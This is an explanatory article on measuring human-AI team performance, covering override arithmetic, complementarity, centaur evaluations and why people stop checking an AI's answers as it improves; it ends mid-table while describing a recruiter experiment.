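# When a human-AI team scores no better than the AI alone

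## What a team score measures and what it leaves out

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that work on the same task and produce one answer. For example, a doctor might read a scan alongside the software's suggested diagnosis, or a programmer might accept, edit or discard code that a model wrote. Researchers can grade the final answer as they would grade one from a person or program working alone, and that grade is the team score. Grading the pair is sensible because hospitals and firms do have people and AI systems work together. But the team score doesn't separate the person's contribution from the AI's.

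In a hypothetical case, a doctor working alone diagnoses 100 patients and gets 80 right. An AI system working alone on the same patients gets 90 right. The doctor then makes the final diagnoses after seeing the AI's, and 90 of those are right. The team's score doesn't show what the doctor did with the AI's diagnoses.

When a doctor working with an AI gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, and the AI alone also gets 90, the doctor may have approved every diagnosis without opening a chart. In that case, the hospital would have been just as accurate without her. Or she may have read every chart, corrected six of the AI's ten mistakes, and replaced six of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones. This would mean she can catch the AI's mistakes, but the score doesn't show it because she made as many of her own. She would have reached 96 if she had left the AI's correct diagnoses alone.

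The arithmetic behind this is short. An override is a case where the person replaces the AI's answer with her own. A correcting override fixes an AI error, and a harmful override spoils a right answer. (Swapping one wrong answer for another changes nothing.) If every answer is either right or wrong, and the AI gives the same answers with and without the doctor, then

team score = AI-alone score + correcting overrides − harmful overrides

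with the overrides counted as a share of all tasks. A team score of 90 beside an AI-alone score of 90 fixes the difference between the two kinds of override at zero. It leaves their size open: none of each, six of each and ten of each all fit.

We can't tell from the doctor's solo score of 80 and the AI's 90 how much she could have added, let alone how much she did. Working alone, she may be right about all ten of the patients the AI gets wrong, or about none of them. Someone who always picked the better of the two diagnoses would score 100 if she is right about all ten, but only 90 if she is right about none.

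### The terms

The AI-alone and human-alone scores measure how well the AI and the human each do on the same tasks without the other. Deference means taking the AI's answer as the final answer. It can be the right choice, since most of the AI's answers in the example are right. Overreliance is accepting the AI's wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting its right ones. The doctor who approved everything overrelied ten times and never underrelied. The doctor who read the charts overrelied four times and underrelied six times, so by this count she also made ten errors.

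Uplift is the team score minus a solo score, and the solo score has to be specified. In the example, uplift over the human alone is 10 points and uplift over the AI alone is zero. In policy discussions the word usually means uplift over the human alone. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run, or were then running, such studies with large language models. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomized trials that compared people who had access to a model with a control group. Seven of the 16 were at least partly about whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The unaided person is the right comparison for that question, because a government worried about a would-be attacker cares little whether the attacker or the chatbot did the thinking. But this comparison can't show what the person adds, because a participant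 who just copies the model's output into the answer box still gets the full uplift.

Complementarity is the stricter standard, which requires the team to score better than either the person or the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give it a value of 1 if the team's error is strictly smaller than the smaller of the two solo errors, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the doctor's error is 20 and the AI's and the team's are both 10, so the value is 0. Ferrario and colleagues mention a looser version that would count a tie, under which the doctor who approves everything would pass. They keep the strict version but note an awkward consequence. If the AI never errs, no team can beat it, so complementarity is impossible, even though a person who simply defers may still be part of a reliable arrangement. A lack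 of complementarity therefore doesn't prove that the doctor is bad.

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model scored 0.5338, averaged over three versions of a stock-management problem, and the better of the two solo conditions scored 0.4842. The team's gain was therefore 0.0496, or about 10 percent. In both solo conditions, the person or model still received recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm, so "solo" meant working without the other partner, not without tools.

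Ferrario and colleagues object that a yes-or-no test of complementarity leaves out how big the gain was and what it took to achieve. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), for example, people scored 25.4 points below the AI, and three ways of combining human and AI answers, each in its best version, scored 0.2 to 0.3 points above the AI. That counts as complementarity, but it is very close to the invented doctor's 90 against 90, and a reader given only the team score couldn't tell that the AI alone would have achieved nearly all of it.

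A rubber-stamp equilibrium is a stable state in which the person approves nearly everything and neither the person nor the designer would gain, by their own measure, from changing that. A good AI can make this state more stable. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which organizations find it harder and more costly to motivate people to oversee an AI as the AI becomes more reliable.

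### Centaur evaluations and the case for them

Most AI benchmarks score a model's output with no person involved. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argued that the machine learning community should use more of what they call centaur evaluations, in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. Their plain-language summary describes the simplest form, in which many people do a writing or coding task with different AI models and the evaluator compares the results.

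The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists three required parts of the design: a human, an interface and a scoring rule. The design specifies who participates and with what training. The interface determines what the person and the model can see and do and how they submit an answer. The scoring rule grades the outcome and can also account for time and computing used. Transcripts of the interaction are optional.

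One reason to test people together with AI is that exam-style benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the models become very good at them. A test without a user also can't show whether a model's explanations make sense to a user or whether it copes with follow-up questions. The other reason is incentives. Haupt and Brynjolfsson think developers build what benchmarks reward, so tests of AI against human performance push the field toward replacing people, while tests of people with AI would push it toward making people more productive.

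Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They use the term "Replacement Paradigm" for the field's habit of declaring a problem solved once an AI working alone beats a human baseline. They share the economic worry about replacing labor, and they add that team evaluations would directly encourage abilities that solo tests neglect, such as asking clarifying questions or expressing doubt. They also point out that the field already evaluates people working with AI when it fears serious harm. For example, it tests whether a model helps someone design a bioweapon, and they think testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate that risk.

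Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests as part of a three-tier proposal: cheap standalone benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users for quick trials of a collaborative design, and real participants for systems close to deployment. They concede that present simulations of users, which run on language models, probably underrepresent fatigue and cognitive bias. The simulated tier may therefore miss rubber-stamping, because a simulated doctor who never tires may go on checking long after a real one has stopped.

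*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models that do a task best alone also give the most help, using seven work tasks. Each model either did the work itself or wrote guidance for a weaker AI model, which then did the work. A panel of AI judges compared the results without knowing which was which. The two rankings of models agreed only modestly, and the best model at doing the work was not the best at guiding on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any model. Because the worker was an AI model, the experiment bears on people only by analogy. Still, it supports the proposers' main premise that a ranking of models by solo performance is a poor guide to which one helps most.

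### The production function and its three baselines

Stanford Digital Economy Lab borrows a tool from economics to set out what a centaur evaluation should report. Economists describe a firm's output as a function of its capital and its labor. Here K is the budget of tokens or computing power, L is the number of minutes of human time, and Y is performance on the task:

Y = f(K, L)

Each AI model has its own f. Setting one input to zero gives the solo scores, f(0, L) for the human and f(K, 0) for the AI, while f(K, L) is the team's score. If the invented doctor spends ten minutes on each patient, then f(0, 10) = 80, f(K, 0) = 90 and f(K, 10) = 90. The page calls for measuring uplift in both directions, which is how much the person improves with the AI and how much the AI improves with the person. It also calls for marginal values, the change in performance from one more minute of human time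 (∂f/∂L) or one more token.

If the person rubber-stamps whatever the AI produces, then f(K, L) = f(K, 0) for every L, and ∂f/∂L is zero. Even if the doctor had an hour per patient, the score would stay at 90.

Equal scores don't prove that the doctor was rubber-stamping the AI's answers. The doctor who made six correcting and six harmful overrides also has f(K, 10) = f(K, 0), and she was working hard. Giving her twenty minutes might separate her from the rubber-stamper, because someone who really reads the charts may do better with more time. It might not, if she has nothing to add however long she looks. The three baselines aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so researchers use other tests, such as planting errors or logging overrides. The baselines do show whether there is anything to explain, since a team score of 90 looks like a success against a baseline of 80 but raises a question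 if the baseline is also 90.

The human-alone score is becoming harder to get than the AI-alone score. *Cyborg evals* quotes a February 2026 update from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, in which 30 to 50 percent of the software developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks from its study because they did not want to do them without AI. The missing tasks are unlikely to be a random sample. Paskov and colleagues also point out that people in a control group can easily get hold of an AI anyway. The AI-alone score needs no participants, but even with L at zero somebody must hand the task to the model, so the evaluator has to settle on a standard prompt. A careless prompt will lower the AI's score and make the person's contribution look larger. The comparison with the AI alone matters most for judging whether the person adds anything, and it is also the easiest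 to run, so leaving it out is hard to excuse.

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the AI alone, people alone, and the two together on a benchmark of programming tasks, with 45 experienced users taking part. The AI alone passed 0.67 percent of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89 percent, and people with an AI coding assistant passed 31.11 percent. The uplift is about 12 percentage points over people alone and about 30 over the AI alone. People could not have reached the team score just by approving what the AI wrote, because the AI alone passed almost none of the tasks.

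The AI scores close to zero on its own because Luo and colleagues designed the tasks that way. They wrote tasks with vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, and kept a task template only if a standard commercial model solved at most 5 percent of its instances and each of several leading models solved at most 10 percent. They also included tedious work that a person would want to delegate. The result is good evidence that complementarity exists and that an evaluator can measure it, but it doesn't show how often ordinary work resembles these tasks. With a stronger model, approving everything the AI produces could again be a good strategy on a given task.

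The people who proposed centaur evaluations ask for these baselines themselves, so none of this should count against them. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a first benchmark on real software issues with four groups: people alone, AI alone, people working with an AI in real time, and people and AI working in turns. They would also record how often participants accept or override the AI's suggestions, and how often they are right to. Those records would reveal a participant who, like the doctor, rubber-stamps the AI's answers.

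The team score causes problems when someone reports or optimizes it by itself, and the definition of a centaur evaluation allows this. The definition requires only a human, an interface and a scoring rule. Stanford Digital Economy Lab encourages evaluators to report the baselines but doesn't require it, and the transcripts that would show who decided what are optional. A leaderboard that ranked teams on f(K, L) alone would still be a centaur evaluation, and so would one that also penalized human time, as the scoring rule may. On the second leaderboard, the doctor who approves each diagnosis in five seconds would rank above the doctor who reads charts for ten minutes, because both score 90 and the first takes less time.

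## Why full delegation gives the best score when the AI is better

The doctor who approves every diagnosis scores 90 because the AI does. A doctor who reads the charts can score higher only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. That is unlikely, because on yes-or-no questions, an AI that is more accurate than the person is also right in most of the cases where the two disagree.

### What an override has to achieve

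Take the answer the person would give without seeing the AI's. In each case either both are right, both are wrong, only the AI is right, or only the person is right. The solo scores are then

AI-alone score = both right + only the AI right

human-alone score = both right + only the person right

The difference between the two scores is therefore the share of cases where only the AI is right minus the share where only the person is right. If the AI scores 10 percentage points higher, then in every 100 cases there are 10 more where only the AI is right than where only the person is. This holds whatever kinds of mistakes the two make.

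Now suppose the person changes the AI's answer only where her own answer differs from it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this condition Agreement in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* The team is then right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong, so its score can differ from the AI's only because of cases where they disagree. The override identity (the team score is the AI-alone score plus correcting overrides minus harmful ones) still holds, but the person can now correct at most the cases that only she gets right.

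Campagner and colleagues study yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. When the person and the AI disagree on such a question, exactly one of them is right, so every override either fixes an error or makes one. The team therefore beats the AI if and only if more than half of the overrides are right, a condition they call Human Correction. They prove that when the AI is better than the person and Agreement holds, this condition is necessary and sufficient for complementarity, since a team that beats the AI also beats the person. The team scored below the AI in four of the seven clinical datasets they examined, and the condition failed in all four. If the person is better than the AI, the condition is reversed, and the AI has to be right in more than half of the disagreements in which she defers to it.

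When the AI is better than the person, most of their disagreements are cases where only the AI is right. A person who overrides the AI at random will therefore be right less than half the time. To be right in more than half of her overrides, she needs some way of telling which disagreements she is likely to be right about.

### A worked example

Suppose the AI answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and the person answers 80 percent correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is right 80 percent of the time whether or not the AI is right. In 100 cases, both are right in 72, only the AI is right in 18, only the person is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those.

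If the person knows only that she disagrees with the AI about a case, she should defer, because an override has an 8 in 26 chance of being right. If she overrides in every disagreement, the team's score falls to 80, the same as hers alone. If she tosses a coin in each disagreement, the team scores 85 on average.

She can do better if she has some clue about which disagreements she is right about, such as a detail in the chart that she knows the AI tends to miss. Say she overrides the AI in half of the 8 cases that only she gets right, and in 10 percent of the 18 that only the AI gets right. She corrects 4 errors and makes 1.8 new ones, and the team scores 92.2. If she still corrects 4 errors but overrides the AI in 30 percent of the 18, she makes 5.4 new errors and the team scores 88.6, worse than the AI alone.

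The same arithmetic with a better AI gives the second column of numbers here.

| Per 100 cases, person alone 80% | AI alone 90% | AI alone 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 18 | 19.6 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 1.6 |
| Team score if she always defers | 90 | 98 |
| Team score if she catches half and spoils 10% | 92.2 | 96.8 |
| Team score if she catches half and spoils 30% | 88.6 | 92.9 |
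| Team score if she wins every disagreement | 98 | 99.6 |

When the AI is 98 percent accurate, the doctor can add at most 1.6 points, and only if she settles every disagreement correctly. They disagree on about 21 cases in 100, and her own diagnosis is wrong in nearly 20 of them. She raised the team's score by 2.2 points with the weaker AI but lowers it by 1.2 points with this one, although her diagnoses and her ability to spot the AI's errors are as good as before.

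The general rule is that overriding pays when

catch rate ÷ spoil rate > only the AI right ÷ only the person right

The catch rate is the share of cases only she gets right in which she overrides the AI, and the spoil rate is the same share for cases only the AI gets right. In the example, her overrides raise the score only if the catch rate is more than 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 times the spoil rate with the AI at 90 percent, and more than 19.6 ÷ 1.6 = 12.25 times with the AI at 98 percent. Someone who catches half and spoils a tenth has a ratio of 5, which is enough for the weaker AI but not for the stronger one. If errors are independent and the person stays at 80 percent, a ratio of 5 is too low once the AI passes about 95.2 percent. After that, approving everything gives a higher score than using her judgment, and it saves the effort of reading the charts.

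It also follows that a person can rely on an AI sensibly without the team beating the AI alone. Researchers often ask for appropriate reliance. By Campagner and colleagues' definition, a person relies appropriately if, when her own answer differs from the AI's, she accepts the AI's answer more often than not when it is right and rejects it more often than not when it is wrong. Suppose the person in the example, with the AI at 90 percent, accepts its answer in 70 percent of the disagreements where it is right and rejects it in 60 percent of those where it is wrong. She meets both conditions, but she corrects 4.8 errors and makes 5.4, so the team scores 89.4 percent. Campagner and colleagues also conclude from their clinical data that appropriate reliance is neither sufficient nor necessary for complementarity.

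The rule about half of all overrides depends on there being two possible answers. If a diagnosis can be any of twenty diseases, the person can replace one wrong answer with another, so the comparison is between overrides that correct an error and overrides that introduce one. A doctor may also change an answer that she and the AI share, either correcting a mistake they both made or abandoning a right answer. Campagner and colleagues extend their result to cover this. The team beats the AI if the net gain from overrides in disagreements is larger than the net loss from abandoning shared answers. Correcting shared mistakes is one way to exceed the ceiling of 1.6 points, but in the example with the better AI, both are wrong at first in only 0.4 cases in 100.

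### Why it matters where the errors fall

The example assumed that the doctor's errors and the AI's are independent. If they tend to find the same cases hard, that assumption overstates how much she can add. If the scores stay at 80 and 90 but both are wrong in 8 cases out of 100 instead of 2, only the doctor is right in 2 cases and only the AI is right in 12. If she corrects the AI in half of those 2 cases and wrongly overrides it in a tenth of those 12, the team scores 89.8, slightly below the AI alone.

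Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this overlap. They had 145 people sort noisy photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence, and ran five image-recognition networks on the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the labels and confidence scores of two people, two networks, or one of each into a single answer. The model estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. So the people and the networks tended to make different mistakes.

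Even so, pairing a person with a network helped only when the difference in their accuracy fell within a fairly narrow range. That range narrows as the correlation between the two rises, and even with zero correlation, a large enough difference would rule out a gain. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good AI advice should be accurate and as independent as possible from human judgment. In their mathematics, however, a higher correlation can improve the merged answer when one of the two is much better than the other.

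The study by Steyvers and colleagues differs from the doctor's case in two important ways. It counted a success when the mixed pair beat both the pair of people and the pair of networks, rather than the better single member. It also used a model to merge the judgments, with confidence scores from both sides, so nobody had to decide when to override. On the noisiest photographs, adding people's confidence ratings to the networks' scores raised accuracy from 70.7 to 72.2 percent, in the version of the model that did not correct for errors specific to each category. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models and estimates the correlation from data in the same way.

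In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide cases into regimes, which are groups of cases where the person and the AI each have a typical loss. (Loss can be any measure of error, so lower is better.) They assume that in each regime the team's loss lies somewhere between the two solo losses, as it would if the person gave some weight to each answer.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) summarizes two impossibility results. Complementarity is impossible if the person's loss and the AI's loss are each the same in every regime, or if one of the two is at least as good as the other in every regime. The second result holds because, if the AI's loss is at least as low as the person's in every regime, the team's loss can't be lower than the AI's in any of them, so it can't be lower on average.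 Constant losses are a special case, because whoever is better on average is then better in every regime.

A person who is worse overall can therefore still help, but only if she is better than the AI on some kind of case. Donahue and colleagues also show that the differences between kinds of case have to be big enough. In both of their examples below, the two kinds of case are equally common, and the average loss is 0.75 for the person and 0.50 for the AI. The person has a quarter of the influence on the answer where she is worse and three quarters where she is better.

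| | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller differences, regime 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Smaller differences, regime 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Larger differences, regime 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Larger differences, regime 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team beats the AI only in the second example. The team's loss also depends on where the person has influence. Donahue and colleagues give a third example with the same solo losses as the first, but the person has 90 percent of the influence where she is worse than the AI and 10 percent where she is better. The team's average loss is 0.79, which is worse than that of either the person or the AI alone.

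### Why confidence is not a safe guide

To improve on an AI that is more accurate overall, a person has to know which cases she judges better than it does. Confidence is not a safe guide to these cases, though many decision tools already show a probability beside the AI's answer. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any rule for choosing between a doctor and an AI by their confidence, such as following whichever is surer, can do worse than the AI alone, even when both give well-calibrated probabilities.

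In this setting, two or more members answer yes-or-no questions and aim to get as many right as possible. Each member gives a calibrated probability. If a calibrated doctor gives each patient in a group a 90 percent chance of disease, then 90 percent of those patients have the disease. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that takes the members' probabilities and returns an answer. Examples include following the most confident member, averaging the probabilities, and taking a majority vote.

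Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member in every possible setting, which is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. They call a rule non-collaborative if it always takes the same member's answer, except in cases of certainty. They prove that every reliable rule is non-collaborative, so any rule that really combines the members' answers will be less accurate than every member in some setting.

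The proof shows how to build such a setting for any rule. For the rule that follows the more confident member, the construction can produce these 82 patients.

| Patients | Have the disease? | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 90% | 20% | Disease (wrong) |
| 36 | Yes | 90% | 100% | Disease |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 20% | Disease |
| 4 | No | 20% | 90% | Disease (wrong) |
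| 36 | Yes | 100% | 90% | Disease |
| 1 | Yes | 20% | 100% | Disease |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 40 patients a 90 percent probability of disease, and 36 of them are ill. She gives another 5 patients a 20 percent probability, and 1 of them is ill. The AI's probabilities match the outcomes in the same way. Working alone, each makes 5 errors. The rule makes 8 because it diagnoses disease in all 82 patients. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same answers as the rule.

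Of all the patients the doctor rates 90 percent likely to be ill, 90 percent are ill. But the ones the AI rates 20 percent likely to be ill are all healthy. The doctor's calibration only measures how often she is right overall, and the rule should have used how often she is right when the AI disagrees.

The general argument is similar. If a rule doesn't always take one member's answer, then for each member there is at least one combination of probabilities where the rule's answer differs from that member's. For each member, Peng and colleagues build a small population in which the rule's answer to that combination is wrong, and add other patients so that everyone stays calibrated. In that population, the rule does worse than that member and no better than any other. The top three rows of the table are the population built for the AI, and the bottom three are the one built for the doctor.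 When the populations are pooled, the rule does worse than every member.

The exception is when a calibrated member gives exactly 0 or 100 percent. That answer is right whatever the other member thinks, so it is always safe to follow. In the table, a rule that takes the AI's answer unless the doctor is certain would correct the AI's error on the single patient in the third row and make 4 errors, one fewer than either member alone. Peng and colleagues suggest organizing a team this way, with one member deciding and the other overriding only obvious mistakes. A probability of 95 percent isn't enough, because it can be badly wrong among the cases where the other member disagrees. In practice, a doctor can rarely justify complete certainty, and a person who feels certain may not be calibrated.

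The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't establish how often combining answers fails in practice. The rule in the table does badly because someone chose the patients to defeat it, and a real hospital's patients may be very different. The theorem is also consistent with the result of the doctor who raised the team's score to 92.2. It doesn't favor the AI, because a rule that always follows the worse member is also reliable. The theorem supports delegating to the better member only when combined with the solo scores, which show who that is.

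The rules the theorem covers also use only the probabilities. A person who examines the patient has other information, and one who has kept a record of past disagreements can learn when to trust herself. Peng and colleagues find that other methods of combining predictions can succeed because of independence between the members and knowledge of how their predictions and the outcomes are related. They doubt that anyone can guarantee independence between a person and an AI, so they recommend gathering data on the two together. The theorem may also not extend beyond yes-or-no questions scored by the share of correct answers. Averaging the probabilities meets the low bar when the measure is squared error, and Peng and colleagues leave open the case of questions with more than two answers.

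### What teams have scored in experiments

Mathematically, a person who scores lower than the AI can still improve on its score if they are good enough. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) checked how often this happened in practice. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported human-alone, AI-alone and team scores. From 5,126 papers, they kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. These experiments predate current AI systems, so they are evidence about how people worked with earlier ones.

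On average, the team scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of its two members (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Measuring the gap in standard deviations makes it possible to average experiments that use different scoring systems. The average doesn't show what share of teams fell short, but Peng and colleagues read the meta-analysis as showing that most studies found no complementarity.

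The same teams outperform the person alone, with an effect of +0.64. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, many studies find this improvement because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so they could improve just by copying it.

Teams scored 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better alone, but 0.46 above the person when the person was better alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves or the AI.

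They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the team 69 percent. By the override identity, for every 100 reviews, people changed 4 more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, the AI would have been right in about 69 percent of the disagreements, nearly the same as in the worked example. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the team 90 percent.

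Rubber-stamping can't explain these losses, because a person who approves everything gets exactly the AI's score. Where the AI was better, the average team must have lost more from overrides that made answers worse than it gained from overrides that improved them. Full deference would have raised its score by about half a standard deviation, so telling people to stop overriding the AI could have improved scores without making anyone better at catching errors.

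Teams also had a positive average effect, +0.19, in the 34 comparisons (about a tenth of the total) that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. With so few comparisons, that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is significantly better than the −0.27 for tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Vaccaro and colleagues think the reason is that creative work mixes parts that need human knowledge with routine parts that an AI can fill in, while in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each did the whole job. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average effect of +0.22 is also too uncertain to count as a gain. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

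The results varied enormously between experiments, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of that variation. Their search also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where a team might be most useful. The main finding is still fairly robust. The average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever single comparison, experiment or paper they left out, and they found no sign of publication bias in it. They did find signs of bias in the comparison with the person alone, where studies with good results seem more likely to be published, so +0.64 is probably too high.

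Most of the experiments scored overall accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in reading scans or deciding bail, a rare error can have extremely serious consequences, so a person who prevents a few of those errors may be worth including even if she lowers average accuracy. In the worked example with the AI at 98 percent, the doctor who catches half and spoils a tenth fixes 0.8 errors and makes about 2 new ones in every 100 cases. If each error she fixes is a missed cancer and each one she makes is an unnecessary follow-up scan, the hospital may well want to keep her despite the lower score.

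## Why the person stops checking

A hospital that keeps a doctor for the rare AI errors she catches relies on her to look for them. Looking takes time and effort, which matter to her but aren't included in the team score. She may therefore approve the AI's diagnosis even when she knows she could have given a better one.

### When approving beats working

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who sees an AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the problem herself. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong. Solving the problem costs her λ in time and mental effort, whether or not she gets it right. She knows the probability that the AI is right, P_AI, and the probability that she would be right, P_H. Her expected payoffs are

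accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when (P_AI − P_H) × (γ + β) ≥ −λ, which rearranges to

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Being right rather than wrong is worth γ + β to her. If she didn't mind effort, she would accept the AI's answer whenever it was at least as likely to be right as her own. Because she does mind it, she also accepts AI answers that are somewhat less likely to be right than her own.

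Suppose λ is 0.02 and γ + β is 0.10. The threshold is then 20 percentage points below the person's own accuracy, so someone who is right 90 percent of the time accepts an AI that is right 70 percent of the time. Doing the work herself would make a right answer 20 points more likely. That is worth 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to her, which only offsets the effort, λ. She knows both probabilities and reasons correctly, but the team scores 70 percent instead of the 90 percent she would score alone.

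A small improvement in the AI can therefore cause a large drop in the team's accuracy. When the AI is right 69 percent of the time, this person does the work herself and gets 90 percent right. If the AI improves to 71 percent, she accepts its answers, and the team's accuracy falls to 71 percent. It doesn't return to 90 percent until the AI's accuracy reaches that level.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find the same jump in a broader model, where a worker can also hand a task to the AI and then check the result. In their illustrative example, a fairly fast worker who is right 75 percent of the time but can't spot the AI's errors does the task by hand if the AI is right 65 percent of the time. If the AI improves to 70 percent, she hands everything over, and her employer gets fewer right answers than before. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty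 that grows with the amount of work she hands over, the switch becomes gradual, but workers still delegate more than is best for the employer.

Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician's chest X-ray diagnoses. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15, while taking about a third less time. We'd expect this from someone giving up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and they offer it only as an illustration.

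The gap between the person's accuracy and the accuracy she will accept grows when effort is burdensome or little is at stake. Holstein and colleagues are most worried about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where people have heavy caseloads and their pay may not reflect the value of independent judgment. The stakes in the rule are the person's own, so a missed cancer, though a disaster for the patient, affects the doctor's choice only through its consequences for her, such as guilt or a lawsuit.

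### What a check is worth

A doctor doesn't have to choose between accepting a diagnosis and starting from scratch. She can also read the AI's diagnosis and look for mistakes. This helps only if there is a mistake and she notices it, so

value of a check = AI's error rate × chance of catching an error × stakes

Suppose she catches half of the AI's errors, has 0.10 at stake on each patient, and needs three minutes for a check.

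| AI's error rate | Value of a check | Checks per error caught | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 20 | 1 hour |
| 4% | 0.002 | 50 | 2.5 hours |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 200 | 10 hours |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the value of a check falls tenfold, even though the person is as good at spotting errors as before. If the effort of a check amounts to 0.002 on the same scale as its value, the check is worth making at the 10 percent error rate but not at 1 percent.

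Huang and colleagues use a more detailed version of this formula. In their model, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail, so catching an error is worth less than the full stakes. The worker also decides how hard to look, and finds fewer errors with each extra bit of effort. She stops checking altogether when even the first bit of effort isn't worth it.

Regular users of AI seem to weigh whether its work is worth checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 of them and found that they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had been right repeatedly. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But another said that when they were really busy, they might not notice their lack of attention, so people sometimes skip checks without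 deciding to.

The simple formula ignores false alarms, which matter more when the AI is more accurate. If a person catches half the errors of a 99 percent accurate AI but changes 1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, checking lowers the score, even if it takes no effort.

The formula also leaves out blame and pride. A doctor who wrongly overrides the AI may have more explaining to do than one who wrongly follows it, which is a reason to approve its answer. But if she has to sign the report, fear of blame may make her check more carefully. She may also enjoy diagnosing patients, or feel that it is her job. Finally, the formula assumes that she knows how often the AI is wrong. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI hand over too much work, while those who underestimate it do more themselves.

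### The recruiter experiment

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, reports an experiment with recruiters that tested whether people put in less effort when the AI is better. It starts with a model of a recruiter who has to accept or reject a candidate. She can follow the AI, or put in the effort to investigate and learn the right answer for certain. She investigates only when the chance that the AI is wrong is high enough to justify that effort. If the effort is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a right decision, the chance has to be above 10 percent. When it is 30 percent, she investigates and always decides correctly. When it is 8 percent, she follows the AI and is wrong 8 percent of the time.

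In this model, a recruiter with a useless AI is always right because she investigates everyone, and a recruiter with a perfect AI is always right too. With an AI in between, she makes mistakes, so a better AI can lead to worse decisions. The argument assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. Dell'Acqua says he assumed this for simplicity, and that a better AI could still lead to worse decisions without it.

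Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters on a freelance platform and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter to work without AI or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI that it was right in about 75 percent, about 85 percent, or more than 99 percent of cases. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each one. The results cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

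Dell'Acqua reports each AI's effect as a difference from the group without AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, added these differences to that group's average to calculate the recruiters' accuracy with no AI, the 75 percent AI and the 85 percent AI. The other accuracy figure and the times here come from the same calculation.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
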